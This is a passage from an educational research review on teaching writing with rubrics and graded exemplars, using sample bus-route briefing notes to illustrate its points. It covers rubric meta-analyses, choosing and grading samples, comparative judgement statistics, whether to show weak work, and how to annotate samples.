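| Self-efficacy, the belief that one can do the task | 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 |

The figure of 0.57 is probably too high. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small studies that find no effect go unpublished. One statistical test found no sign of this, but the researchers also calculated corrected figures of 0.45 if the problem is moderate and 0.33 if it is severe. They preferred 0.45, but their abstract prints it beside the interval 0.31 to 0.83, which belongs to the uncorrected 0.57.

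For a teacher, the spread of results matters as much as the average. The researchers estimated that a new, similar study could find an effect anywhere from −0.56 to 1.70, so in some classes a rubric may do nothing or even harm. They found no link between the effect and the number of criteria or levels. In most of the studies, students also assessed their own or one another's work, and some studies added other aids such as a model assignment. The average is therefore an estimate for rubrics used within a course of teaching, and it doesn't show what happens when a teacher just hands one out or how rubrics compare with exemplars.

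To find out why the results vary so much, Jonsson and colleagues examined the 15 studies in the meta-analysis that scored best for research quality. They grouped the studies by whether their effect sizes were above or below about 0.41, and compared what the teachers had done. Every effect was above the cut-off in seven studies and below it in six, and the other two had mixed results.

In the successful studies, somebody tended to explain to students what the rubric meant and how to use it, and students tended to use it in a cycle of writing, getting feedback or assessing their own work, and revising. In one study, elementary school children underlined a phrase in the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", with a coloured pencil and then marked where they had done this in their draft. If they couldn't find a place, they wrote themselves a reminder. By contrast, in a study where the researchers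 posted a rubric on an online discussion board without instructions, the four effects ranged from −0.18 to 0.12.

These features don't guarantee success. According to Jonsson and colleagues' summary of the 15 studies, teachers in three of the unsuccessful ones also explained the rubric, trained students to use it, arranged feedback and allowed revision. Jonsson and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were at fault. One team asked ten-year-olds whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals, and gave them a rubric with criteria for using science words, including plenty of detail and giving an answer that made sense. A child who didn't know how sugar dissolves could not find out from the rubric. Another team admitted that primary pupils would find its rubric's format difficult.

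The review covers few studies, and some give little detail about the teaching. Jonsson and colleagues recommend treating the findings mainly as hypotheses. Still, the finding that students need a chance to revise is consistent with the experiments above, in which every student had one.

### Which to hand out

A rubric alone seems best when students can already manage the kind of writing required and most of what makes the work good can be listed as parts. This was true of the research proposals, since a proposal either describes its participants fully or leaves something out. A public administration student revising a Route 27 note needs only the rubric to see that the recommendation belongs at the top or that an objection is missing. The teacher should go through the rubric with the class and leave time for a revision. If the teacher also marks with the rubric, students' marks may improve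 faster than their skill.

Giving a rubric together with a sample seems best for beginners and weaker writers, provided the teacher connects the two. Someone who has never seen a briefing note may not know what "weighs the evidence against its own recommendation" refers to. The German pupils had a short sample with each criterion marked in it, an exercise in finding the criteria, and a ticked sheet about their own essay, so a teacher who uses only the sample is not repeating that experiment. Adding margin comments as well is probably not worth the time, at least for weaker writers and for structure.

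If a teacher emails students a rubric and several samples without explaining how they relate, students will probably turn to the best sample and neglect the rest. A teacher with no time to explain would do better to send only the rubric.

There is less evidence for using exemplars alone. Students who did so improved by almost four points out of 30, but there was no control group to show how much of that the exemplars caused. Exemplars alone may suit work in which overall quality matters more than the presence of particular parts because, as Sadler argued, no wording can fully define a standard. None of these experiments tested that idea fairly, because none compared exemplars alone with a rubric on work that markers judged as a whole.

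None of the studies measured whether students became better judges of work, either. If that is the teacher's main aim, a rubric's two-point advantage on a revised draft has little bearing on the choice.

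## Selecting the samples and agreeing on their grades

A teacher who wants to show the class some graded Route 27 notes has to find them first. Two studies describe how teachers choose samples and their reasons for doing so. *Why Lecturers use Exemplars and how they use them* reports questionnaire answers from 44 lecturers at a faculty of education in Auckland, 38 of whom used exemplars, and interviews with 14. Smyth and Carless (2020), in *Theorizing how teachers manage the use of exemplars*, interviewed and observed twelve teachers of academic English at a Hong Kong university. Neither study measured whether one choice taught students more than another.

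### Student work or the teacher's own

The Auckland lecturers preferred to use work by earlier students, and usually wrote their own samples only when they had nothing suitable. One of them thought students take more notice of authentic work because they can see themselves producing it. Student work also contains things a teacher wouldn't think to invent.

Writing the samples gives the teacher more control. The strong and middling passages about Route 27 raise the same two objections, so a student comparing them can concentrate on how each one weighs those objections. Two real student notes would rarely match so well. But the teacher may write to fit the rubric, as with the three research proposals. One compromise is to change one thing in a real note, for example by deleting the sentence that gives the cost of keeping the early buses.

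In Hong Kong, six of the twelve teachers used published texts, including journal articles and a 38-page government report, to show the choices that experienced writers make. Three used samples from the course textbook, which left them little or no choice of samples, and three used student work. A published text can show what a type of document looks like, but nobody has graded it against the course standard, so students can't learn from it what a merit grade requires.

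### Whole pieces or extracts

Nearly all the Auckland lecturers showed extracts when they explained an assignment. They worried that a complete assignment would overwhelm students, and an extract let them go straight to a good introduction or a good use of literature. For exercises in judging quality, they tended to use longer extracts, and a few used a complete assignment.

Hawe, Dixon and Hamilton, who ran the Auckland study, thought this habit was risky. Following Sadler, they argued that the parts of a complex piece of work depend on one another, and that students who see only parts may come to treat quality as a list of things to include. For example, the promised saving in the note is £310,000 in the opening but £270,000 in the fourth paragraph. Each paragraph looks fine on its own, so only a reader of the whole note can notice the inconsistency.

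Whole samples take time to read and discuss. One Auckland lecturer gave groups 12 to 15 minutes to judge four discussions of three to four pages each, and some groups looked at only one or two. Another gave her class a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words, the length they would have to write, and ten minutes to read it silently before anyone spoke. She spent two 90-minute sessions on two such reports. A two-page briefing note is short enough to show whole. With a long report, the teacher could let students read one complete sample and then use extracts.

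### How many samples, and how good

Teachers show few samples in practice, although Sadler's point that more criteria call for more samples suggests showing many. In the Hong Kong classes, seven teachers used one sample, three used two, and two used several short extracts. Some of those who used only one said they would like to show a range, and gave lack of time as their main reason for not doing so. The Auckland lecturers tried to present three or four, mostly so that students wouldn't treat any one sample as a recipe. One lecturer showed three assignments that had each earned an A in a different way.

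Route 27 seems to need at least two good notes, one that recommends minibuses and one that recommends keeping the bus, so that students don't think a good note has to make a particular recommendation. The Auckland lecturers agreed only slightly with showing a range of achievement, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement). The next section discusses whether to add weak notes.

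To explain a task, some lecturers chose work from the middle or bottom of the A range, or a B+, because they expected a top A to make some students think the standard was out of reach. Others thought high-quality work motivated students. One of them used only A-grade work, even when she asked the class to suggest improvements, because she wanted students to aim high. Hawe and her colleagues cite studies in which exemplars raised some students' confidence and lowered others', so the worry is reasonable, but the lecturers had not tested whether using slightly weaker work helped. If most of a class is writing 17-mark notes, a 24-mark note is probably a more useful first sample than a 29-mark one, because students can more easily see what to change in their own work to reach it.

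### Permission and anonymity

At least one Auckland course asks on the assignment coversheet for permission to use students' work as samples, so the lecturers can build up a stock as they mark. But students answer before they know their grade, and one who agreed may feel differently if their assignment becomes the class's example of weak work. In that case, it would be considerate for the lecturer to ask again or write the weak sample instead. One Auckland lecturer also reminds her students that a weaker sample is not an opportunity to put somebody down.

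Taking the name off the front page may not be enough. If the writer mentions a job at the hospital, classmates may well recognise them, so the teacher has to check for such details too. The teacher should remove names before colleagues grade the note. Sadler, in *Grade integrity and the representation of academic achievement*, lists a student's reputation among the sources of bias in marking and recommends anonymous work as a partial remedy.

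### Why one teacher's grade is not enough

Suppose a teacher presents a note as a merit, worth 21, when most of their colleagues would have given it 17. A student who thought it middling was right, but now learns to lower their standard. This can happen even if the teacher hides the grade and lets the class guess it, because the teacher announces it after the discussion.

Such disagreement is normal. In the SEDA essay, Graham Gibbs reports that when he had several markers grade the same final-year project reports, most reports received marks one or two degree classes apart, and agreement was rare. A British degree class is usually ten percentage points wide, and a two-class gap is the difference between an upper second and a third. Gibbs also recalls an older review by Roy Cox, which included studies where the marker accounted for more of the variation in marks than the student did. The external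 examiners described earlier seldom agreed on a ranking, even though they were experienced.

Sadler separates random error, such as the effect of tiredness or a deadline, from bias, which pushes marks in a consistent direction. Averaging reduces random error. If single marks for a note scatter around its proper mark with a standard deviation of 3, the average of four independent marks scatters with a standard deviation of 1.5. But if all four markers overvalue elegant prose, their average will still be too high for an elegantly written note.

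Choosing samples is easier than marking a class, because a teacher has to give every student a grade but can discard any sample. In the simplest procedure, two or three colleagues grade a shortlist without seeing one another's marks, and the teacher keeps the notes whose grades they agree on. This tends to exclude unusual work. Some markers would give the note about the hospital entrance 19 and others 27, so the class would never see it unless the markers discussed it.

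### Comparative judgement

Markers who disagree about marks may still agree about which of two samples is better, because people compare work more consistently than they rate it. Comparative judgement uses this consistency to score work without anyone giving a mark.

*Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) explains the procedure. The organiser removes the names, loads the notes into a website, and sets one broad question, such as "Which is the better briefing note?" A judge sees two notes, picks the better one, and moves on to another pair. Judges usually need no training. Several people share the work, since one may care most about the argument and another about accuracy. The website pairs the notes at random but shows each one equally often.

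A formula called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the choices into a score for each note. If notes A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a judge prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = e^(a−b) / (1 + e^(a−b))

Here e is the number 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters:

| A's lead over B | Chance that A wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
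| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

The software has to work backwards from the judges' choices to the scores. Suppose judges compare three notes, A, B and C, with 20 comparisons for each pair. A beats B 15 times, B beats C 15 times, and A beats C 18 times. The calculation is easier with each note's strength, which is e raised to the power of its score, because A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

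The software starts by giving every note a strength of 1, which predicts that each will win half of its 40 comparisons. A won 33, B won 20 and C won 7. The software multiplies each strength by the actual wins divided by the expected wins, which gives 1.65, 1 and 0.35. It then recalculates the expected wins and corrects the strengths again, repeating this until the strengths stop changing. They settle in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1. This gives A a 9/12, or 75%, chance of beating B, which matches the judges' choice of A in 15 out of 20 comparisons. Converting the strengths back to scores with an average of zero gives 1.1 for A, 0 for B and −1.1 for C.

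Real choices never fit this neatly, so the software finds the scores that make the judges' choices most probable. Judges don't need to compare every pair. In the example, if nobody had compared A with C, the other results would still imply odds of 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, in A's favour. Thirty notes make 435 possible pairs, and judges can skip many of them.

### Picking samples away from the borders

The scores put the notes in order but don't contain any grades. The teachers still have to read through the notes in that order and agree where merit work begins and ends. For example, they might decide that a merit runs from 0.5 to 3.1.

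Each score also has a standard error, which measures how far it may be from the score that unlimited judging would give. For each of the note's comparisons, the software multiplies the chance of winning by the chance of losing. It then adds up the results and divides 1 by the square root of the total. A comparison between equals adds 0.25 to the total and a 90–10 mismatch adds only 0.09, so close comparisons are more informative. Suppose that every note here has a standard error of about 0.6. The true score is then very likely to be within 1.2, or two standard errors, of the calculated score.

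| Note | Score | Likely range | Chance of beating a note on the lower border | Use as a merit sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.7 | −0.5 to 1.9 | 55% | No, it may not be a merit |
| E | 1.8 | 0.6 to 3.0 | 79% | Yes |
| F | 2.7 | 1.5 to 3.9 | 90% | No, it may be better than a merit |

D and F may both be merits, but students who study them could easily learn the wrong grade boundary. If the merit band were narrower than 2.4, no note could pass this test. The teachers would then need either fewer, wider grades or more comparisons (about four times as many to halve the standard error).

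Comparative judgement ranks work before it is graded, whereas Sadler held that students deserve a grade for the quality of their work without comparison with other students, and that any ranking should follow from the grades. His principles would rule the method out if a teacher used it to hand out a fixed share of merits. They are a weaker objection when the comparisons serve only to pick samples and the teachers set the borders by reading the notes against the standard. A score still depends on which notes were in the pile, so 1.8 in this year's class and 1.8 in last year's can mean different things. Teachers can put some of last year's samples into the new pile to connect the two.

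### How many comparisons, and how far to trust the result

A common rule is to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are notes, though researchers have suggested multiples from 5 to 17. For thirty notes this means 300 comparisons, with each note appearing in 20 of them. At four minutes each, the comparisons take 20 hours. If the teacher first narrows the pile to twelve plausible notes, they take eight hours, or two hours each for four teachers. For five notes or fewer, Jones and Davies suggest asking each judge to put them in order.

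Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of data in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* and found that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues pooled 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* and found generally high reliability but large differences between assessments. Assessments judged by experts or fellow students were more likely than those judged by novices to reach the point where extra comparisons add little.

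Researchers can measure reliability directly by splitting the judges into two groups at random, calculating the scores separately for each group, and checking how closely they match. In an example from Jones and Davies, two independent groups judged the same 18 test answers and their scores correlated at 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The more common measure is scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in the scores reflects real differences. It is the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) minus the average squared standard error, divided by the variance. If the notes' scores have a standard deviation of 2 and standard errors of 0.6, it is (4 − 0.36)/4, or 0.91. If the notes are more alike, with a standard deviation of 1, the same errors reduce it to 0.64. Researchers have usually accepted 0.7, but Kinnear and colleagues concluded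 that the statistic is a reliable stand-in for agreement between judges only if the threshold is raised to 0.8.

The main criticism of this statistic is that it can be too high. According to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, earlier research found that this may happen when certain algorithms choose the pairs, when the judges hold different standards, or when the notes differ little in quality.

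Adaptive algorithms save time by pairing notes whose scores so far are close, but they can make a chance gap look real. If one of two equally good notes wins its first few comparisons by luck, the algorithm moves it up among stronger notes and rarely tests it against its equal again. Jones and Davies therefore advise random pairing. In the article's simulations, estimating the spread accurately took many comparisons. The article recommends 41 per piece, though the figure depends partly on the conditions simulated. For thirty notes, that would be 615 comparisons if each one counts towards both notes, about twice what the usual rule gives.

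Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) made a broader criticism in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, objecting that the method was spreading, even to high-stakes tests, on the basis of relatively little research. Jones and Inglis (2023) responded in *The validity of comparative judgement* by summarising their own programme's findings on validity and reliability. Jones also co-wrote the guide and the analysis of 101 datasets, so a good deal of the favourable evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Choosing samples carries lower stakes than such tests, because a teacher who picks a poor sample can replace it the next year.

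Judges with different standards are harder to deal with. Splitting them at random may not expose the problem, because each half will contain some of both camps and produce the same compromise. The software can flag a judge whose choices often go against the final scores, but it can't flag an even split, such as when half the judges love the hospital note and half think it fails to answer the question. That note would win and lose about equally often and finish in the middling band, where no judge would have put it. Before using any sample, the teachers should look at which notes it beat and which it lost to.

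## Showing strong and weak work together

Once colleagues agree on the grades of a few Route 27 notes, the teacher has to decide whether to give the class weak ones as well as good ones. The American undergraduates who received weak research proposals ignored them, so a teacher needs a clear reason to include weak notes.

### What a second sample rules out

Suppose the class sees only this passage, which earned 6 marks for weighing the evidence against its own recommendation:

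> We recommend keeping Route 27 for one more year. About 200 of its daily passengers are hospital staff on early shifts, and in the next town's trial, one in four early minibuses came late. Replacing the bus with minibuses would save about £310,000 a year, which is a large sum, so we would switch after that year if the minibus company can show by then that its early services run on time.

A student trying to work out what earned the 6 marks has several candidates. The recommendation comes first, there are three figures, the language is plain, and the writer wants to keep the bus. Now the teacher adds a version that earned 3:

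> We recommend keeping Route 27. About 200 of its daily passengers are hospital staff on early shifts, and in the next town's trial, one in four early minibuses came late. Replacing the bus would save about £310,000 a year. The city should consider this cost when it sets next year's budget and review the service regularly.

The weaker version has everything on the student's list, so the list can't explain the missing 3 marks. The two versions differ only in their last sentence. In the first, the saving changes the advice, because the city keeps the bus for a year and on a condition. In the second, the advice would be the same without the last sentence.

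Psychologists call a pair like this a near miss. *Learning from comPA(I)Ring exemplars* (Mombaers, Van Gasse and De Maeyer, 2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Gentner, who held that by lining up two things part by part, people notice what the parts share and where matching parts differ. In one experiment the paper cites, four-year-olds were shown either one hat or two and taught a name for them. Those who had seen two were better at applying the name to a sombrero and not to an igloo, which looks more like the original hat but can't be worn.

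The last section suggested showing students two good samples that make opposite recommendations. This lets students rule out the recommendation as what makes the samples good, but the samples may share many other features that could explain their quality. If the class also had a weakened copy of one sample, students could compare strong work with weak work too.

Near misses also have limits. Each one isolates a single property, so a teacher with five criteria would need several pairs. A short passage also can't show a fault that runs through a whole note.

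Outside writing, there is good evidence that comparing helps. *Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which business students who compared two negotiation scenarios were more than twice as likely to use the strategy as students who analysed the same scenarios separately. In another, medical students who compared X-rays of disease with normal ones did better on a later diagnosis test than students who had studied only the diseased ones. An essay takes much longer to read than an X-ray, though, and the reader has to remember the first essay while reading the second.

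### What writers take from a weak sample

Lin-Siegler and others ran the most direct test of weak writing samples that Bouwer and colleagues mention. American sixth-graders who saw stories of contrasting quality wrote better stories than those who saw only good ones, and more accurately identified what needed improving in their own.

An older experiment with undergraduates gave a less favourable result. In *Learning to Write in a Genre*, Charney and Carlson (1995) asked 95 psychology students to write the method section of a report on a memory experiment. A method section describes an experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it. The students watched a video of the experiment and received a fact sheet that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones, such as where the researchers bought the paper. Twenty-two students had no samples. The other 73 could consult three while writing, either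 all good or one good, one moderate and one poor. Half the students in each sample group saw the grades. The samples described a different experiment, so students couldn't simply copy them.

Four teaching assistants rated the results. Students with samples scored higher on organisation, 4.1 out of 5 against 3.7, but not on including the right information or leaving out the wrong information. Using mixed samples instead of all good ones made no difference to the ratings, and neither did showing students the grades. But the raters did not agree closely, so they could have missed a small difference.

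Charney and Carlson then checked each text for more than 80 specific facts. They grouped the facts by the samples that contained them and calculated how often students used them:

| Facts that appeared | No samples | Three good samples | Good, moderate and poor samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in good samples | 42% | 64% | 51% |
| Only in the moderate or poor sample | 32% | 35% | 41% |

Students given mixed samples were more likely than the others to use facts that came only from the weaker samples. Showing them the grades didn't prevent this (the rate was 41% with grades and 42% without). Some of those facts were worth including, but the moderate sample contained about two thirds of the details that experienced psychologists had judged unnecessary.

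Seeing samples raised students' use of facts from good samples by 15 percentage points and of facts from weaker ones by 7, which suggests that students could tell which samples were better, even without grades. The bigger drawback of the mixed set was probably the essential facts it left out. Each group had three samples, so every weak sample replaced a good one. Three good samples together covered nearly 90% of the essential facts, while a single one covered between 58% and 72%. This is a reason to add a weak sample to the good ones instead of replacing a good one with it.

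These students read the samples and kept them on the desk while they wrote. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a teacher hands out a mixed set without asking students to compare the samples.

### Comparing pairs or applying criteria

Bouwer and colleagues compared two ways of judging sample essays. In their study, 40 business students in Flanders had to write a one-page essay in English. Before writing, they spent 30 minutes judging ten essays by the previous year's students, which ranged from very poor to very good. Half scored one essay at a time from 0 to 6 on four sets of criteria: content and structure, grammar, coherence, and vocabulary. The other half saw two essays at a time and chose the better one, with the same criteria available for reference. Both groups could comment on each essay's strengths and weaknesses.

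Choosing was faster. Students took 2.9 minutes to compare two essays and 5.6 minutes to score one, so on average the comparing group saw every essay twice while the scoring group got through half of them. The two groups judged about equally reliably and largely agreed on the order of the essays. Their comments on strengths were also similar, but they noticed different weaknesses:

| Comments on weaknesses that mentioned | Comparing pairs | Scoring by criteria |
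|---|---|---|
| Content and structure | 76% | 57% |
| Grammar | 13% | 32% |
| Vocabulary | 10% | 31% |

The scoring group had to mark grammar and vocabulary separately, so it isn't surprising that they looked for faults there. With a briefing note, a teacher would probably prefer students to notice that the objections don't affect the advice before they notice a spelling mistake.

Students then had up to 90 minutes to write their own essays, and nine assessors judged these by comparative judgement. The comparing group scored 0.62 higher on the scale from the last section, which means an average essay from that group would be judged better than an average essay from the scoring group about 65% of the time. The effect size was 0.40, but with 20 students in each group the p-value was 0.21, and by a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere between −0.2 and 1.0. Bouwer and colleagues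 estimated that they would have needed 98 students in each group to detect an effect of this size reliably.

Both groups read weak essays as well as strong ones. Without a group that read only strong essays, or none, the experiment provides evidence about the task but not about whether weak samples help. The comparing group said afterwards that they would have liked to be told whether their choices were right.

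### An experiment in which pairs did not help

Mombaers and colleagues expected pupils to learn more from sample texts shown in pairs than from texts shown one at a time. They worked with 77 Flemish pupils aged 15 to 17. Each pupil first listed the features of a good argumentative text, as advice for a friend who had never written one, and then wrote one. The pupils then spent 30 minutes with six sample texts. One group read the texts one at a time, and the others read them in pairs that were similar in quality, near misses, or very different. Afterwards, pupils revised their advice, and the researchers gave points for each correct feature.

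| Samples | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 8.1 | 13.0 | 4.9 |
| Pairs of similar quality | 8.6 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| Near misses | 8.8 | 10.8 | 2.1 |
| Pairs of very different quality | 9.7 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

(Gains come from the unrounded scores.)

The gains in the last two groups could be due to chance, and so could the differences between the four groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show that contrasting pairs are worse, let alone that they are better.

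The researchers suggested several explanations, including that comparing two whole texts may overload working memory. The most useful explanation is that the groups answered different questions. Pupils who read one text at a time had to say what was good and not so good about it. Pupils with pairs only had to list similarities, or similarities and differences, so they could answer that both texts were about the same subject and that one was longer, without judging the quality of either.

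The scoring may also have favoured the first two groups. Pupils earned points for naming parts such as a counterargument, and pupils in these groups had more to name because they saw six fairly complete texts. The weaker texts in the last two groups contained fewer of those parts. Mombaers and colleagues didn't ask for a second piece of writing, so the pupils may have learned something from the contrasts that a list of features couldn't show.

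### Design classes and the case against failing work

Design teachers have long asked students to look at earlier solutions before producing their own. In *A systematic literature review of student evaluation of peer exemplars*, Thorne, Mentzer and colleagues (2024) wanted to know which samples these teachers should choose. They found little research on this in design and engineering, so they drew on 33 articles from many subjects.

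One of these came from a course in interaction design, the design of how people use digital products. Hendry and Tomitsch had students mark earlier projects that had earned a pass, a credit or a high distinction, then hear the teacher explain the real marks. One student said of the wait for the teacher's verdict that "the suspense was killing you". Hendry and Tomitsch left out failed work because they thought it would draw attention to what not to do and might damage students' belief that they could succeed. In an earlier study by Hendry and others, students whose teachers had dwelt on the errors in poor samples felt less confident about starting the assignment.

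Thorne and colleagues noticed that the studies reporting better student work had generally not used low-quality samples, and they recommended showing a range that goes no lower than a pass. The recommendation may be sensible, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. They count Bouwer's study among the favourable ones and list it as using average and high-quality essays, but its essays went down to very poor and its improvement could have been chance. A study by Yucel and others fits the pattern, since it used strong and weak samples and found that participants earned lower marks than non-participants. But that programme also lacked a teacher-led discussion, and students disliked its peer review.

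There is some evidence against showing only strong work. *The State of Learning by Evaluating*, a research summary from RM Compare, a company that sells software for judging work, reports that students who saw only high-quality samples sometimes rated excellent ones as average, apparently because they had nothing to compare them with. It also reports that students who saw only weak samples were less able to explain what an improvement would look like. The company has an interest in people comparing work, so these findings need checking before they can be relied on.

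Bouwer and colleagues also mention a study by Bartholomew and others in which design students who judged pairs of their classmates' work later outperformed students who only shared and discussed their work. This suggests that choosing between pieces has a benefit beyond looking at them, but the students were judging classmates' work, not samples from an earlier year.

### What students say about weak samples

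For *Are Assessment Exemplars Perceived to Support Self-Regulated Learning in Teacher Education?*, Grainger, Heck and Carey (2018) posted past essays on the websites of six courses for trainee teachers at an Australian university. Of about 300 students enrolled, 72 answered a survey. Of these, 88% valued having just two samples, one at the top grade and one at a pass, and 55% wanted one for every grade. The researchers had expected students to value the failed essay, but in written comments students called it unhelpful, demotivating and distracting.

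Thorne and colleagues describe a study by Bell and others in which students saw no poor samples and asked for some. Students may like the idea of seeing a failed essay more than they like reading one, or the two groups may have differed.

A survey like this is good evidence of how students feel about a sample and whether they intend to use it. Both matter, because students learn nothing from a sample they find depressing and close after a page. But it isn't evidence of what they learned, and this one did not compare marks. The respondents were volunteers, perhaps the more interested quarter of the students, and only one of the six courses had posted an essay at every grade. Grainger and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that students' good opinion of exemplars was not matched by better performance.

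### When excellent work discourages

The risk of showing excellent work is better measured. Rogers and Feller (2016), in *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, studied a free online course with more than 150,000 enrolments. Students who completed its one written assignment had to assess at least three classmates' essays, which the course assigned at random. By chance, some read excellent essays and others ordinary ones, so the researchers could treat the course as an experiment. They followed 5,740 students and recorded who earned a certificate, which required a final grade of at least 85.

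About 68% of students who read essays of average quality earned a certificate, compared with 64% of those who read essays more than one standard deviation above average and only 45% of the 100 students who read the best essays. Reading poor essays made no difference.

The random assignment makes it likely that the essays caused the drop. How large it is, and whether it would occur in an ordinary class, are less certain:

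- The fall to 45% rests on 100 people, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The researchers had predicted a steady decline and found the sharp drop when they examined the data further. The four-point gap is more secure but much smaller. In a class of 30, it would amount to about one student.
- Students without a certificate had not necessarily left. Some may have continued and finished with a grade below 85.
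- These were mostly adults, studying online in a course that about 2% of those enrolled completed. A student who has paid for a degree can't walk away from one assignment so easily.
- Nobody told students how good the essays were compared with the rest, and no teacher discussed them.

In a second experiment, on motivation, Rogers and Feller paid 361 people to write a short answer to an essay question and then assess either two excellent answers or two poor ones. The participants could then write another answer for a chance of a small bonus. According to Memory Key's *seeing exemplary peer work can undermine student performance*, a summary of the article, 43% of those who had read the poor answers wrote again, but only 27% of those who had read the excellent ones did. Readers of the excellent answers also felt less capable of writing one as good, and cared less about being able to. Nobody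 read average answers, or one of each, so part of the gap could be due to the poor answers encouraging people.

Rogers told Education Week (2016) that the harm comes "if you believe the exceptional work is actually typical". If he is right, a teacher could prevent much of it by telling students that only two notes in last year's class reached 27 marks, and by showing them a 21-mark note as well. Neither experiment tested this. In the online course, students who read one superb essay and two ordinary ones would have been nearer the middle of the scale, where completion rates were normal, but the researchers did not separate them from students who read three fairly good essays.

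Rogers and Feller expected weaker writers to be discouraged more than stronger ones. They found no sign of this, although they had too few students to detect anything but a large difference. A teacher therefore can't assume that the best students in the class won't be discouraged, even though Education Week described the discouraged students as struggling.

### When a weak sample earns its place

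A weak sample is worth including when it isolates a mistake the class is making. If most first drafts mention objections to the recommendation but then ignore them, the 3-mark passage about next year's budget is a good choice, because many students will recognise their own drafts in it. A 1-mark passage that leaves out the objections would teach these students nothing new. Passing work with one clear fault is usually more useful than failed work with many, and it avoids the discouragement that students reported.

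Teachers should add a weak sample only if they are also handing out at least two good ones and have class time for a task that uses it. Without a task, students will probably skip it or, like the psychology students, pick up some of its contents along with those of the better samples.

The task should require students to read both samples. One task that fits the evidence is to hand out the two passages without marks and ask each student to write down which is better and which sentence decided it. The question has to be about quality, since the Flemish pupils who only listed similarities and differences gained little. The teacher then announces the marks, which the business students had missed, and asks everyone to rewrite the weaker passage so that it deserves a 6. In several of the studies that Thorne and colleagues reviewed, students corrected or improved a poor sample, but none of the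 experiments above measured whether this helps.

At the business students' pace, comparing two one-page essays takes about three minutes, so a pair of short passages should take no more than 15 minutes, including the rewriting. Students can then put the weak version away before they return to their own drafts.

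## Annotating the samples and posting them for students

Many students will read the Route 27 notes at home, without a teacher there to point out the sentence that decided a mark. A teacher who posts samples on the course page can annotate them by explaining the marks beside the text.

### What an annotation has to do

A useful comment identifies a feature of the passage, the criterion it affects, and why the passage earns this grade and not the next one. Edge Hill University's *Policy for the Assessment of Academic Referencing* shows one way to lay this out, with fragments of student writing and specimen comments in boxes. The comments follow the university's description of what it expects at that level of study.

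The middling passage about Route 27 earned 3 marks out of 6 for weighing the evidence against its own recommendation. The writer mentions that early minibuses may be less reliable and that some older passengers dislike booking, advises the city to "monitor these issues", and concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

A hurried teacher might write:

> Some good points, but this needs more critical analysis. 3/6

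This is a poor annotation. It doesn't identify the good points, and only a student who already knows what "critical analysis" means here can act on it. Other students could easily respond by adding a third objection to their own drafts, which would still earn 3. A better annotation would be:

> This note scores 3 out of 6 for weighing the evidence. It raises two real objections, unreliable early minibuses and the dislike of booking, so it scores higher than a note that leaves them out. But it treats both as equally serious, and "monitor these issues" would fit any objection to any plan. To earn 5, the writer would have to decide which objection matters more, then change the advice or explain why it still holds.

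A student can now see what puts the passage above the weak level and what keeps it below the strong one. The comment also leaves the student something to work out, because it doesn't mention that another writer kept the two earliest buses.

The strong passage already has the top grade, so its annotation should compare it with the grade below. The teacher could write that the passage would have earned a 4 if the writer had described the problem with early minibuses but left the advice unchanged.

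Some comments should warn students about features that don't affect the mark. In *A Learning Analytics-informed Activity to Improve Student Performance* (Williams, Lluka and Chunduri, 2021), first-year physiology students scored sample exam answers before they heard the teacher's scores. They tended to overrate long answers and underrate short ones that relied on a diagram. If the best bus note is also the shortest, a comment should point out that being short didn't lower its mark.

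Margin comments can't deal with a fault that runs through a whole note, such as two savings figures that contradict each other, so the teacher also needs to write a short paragraph at the end explaining the overall mark.

Guidance from the University of Sussex suggests an exercise in which students match comments to samples. A teacher can try the exercise on a colleague before posting the samples. If the colleague can't tell which passage a comment belongs to, the comment is too general.

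### What students make of the comments

Handley and Williams, in *From Copying to Learning* (2011), addressed the common complaint that comments on a finished assignment are irrelevant to the next one. Before handing in their own assignments, students could read other people's annotated and marked assignments online and post questions to tutors and classmates on a discussion board. A summary for teachers by Avondale College of Higher Education describes the participants as second-year undergraduates, and Grainger and colleagues put the cohort at 400.

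Most of the students liked having the samples. They found them useful for seeing how to structure and lay out the work and for learning what tutors expected, and some wanted to match or beat the quality they saw.

Bell, Mladenovic and Price (2013) asked students about marking guides, grade descriptors (written descriptions of the work expected at each grade) and annotated exemplars. Students reported being highly engaged with the annotated exemplars. But according to Grainger and colleagues, who don't give the total number of students, eleven found the material too detailed and prescriptive, particularly the annotated exemplars. Grainger and colleagues also cite the study for the risk that students use a sample as a template and never connect it to the criteria.

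Some students want a recipe to follow, like the trainee teacher in Grainger and colleagues' survey who called the distinction-level essay a "bible". The wording of the comments can make copying, which a later section covers, more or less likely. Students can follow "Keep the two earliest buses and subtract the cost" without understanding it, while "decide which objection matters more" requires them to think about their own evidence. Adie (2014), in *Using annotations to inform an understanding*, cites similar warnings that overly specific written standards can lead students to comply with the criteria instead of learning deeply.

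Comments can also confuse students. The trainee teachers generally found the samples useful with or without annotations (70% on one question and 82% on the other), but only 58% said they understood the annotations. The researchers had tied each comment to the rubric, but in most of the undergraduate and diploma teaching nobody discussed the samples. Some of the remaining 42% may have had no comments to understand, because two of the six courses posted only unannotated samples. Even so, a teacher should ask a few students to explain a comment in their own words before posting it to everyone.

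### Comparing this year's marks with last year's

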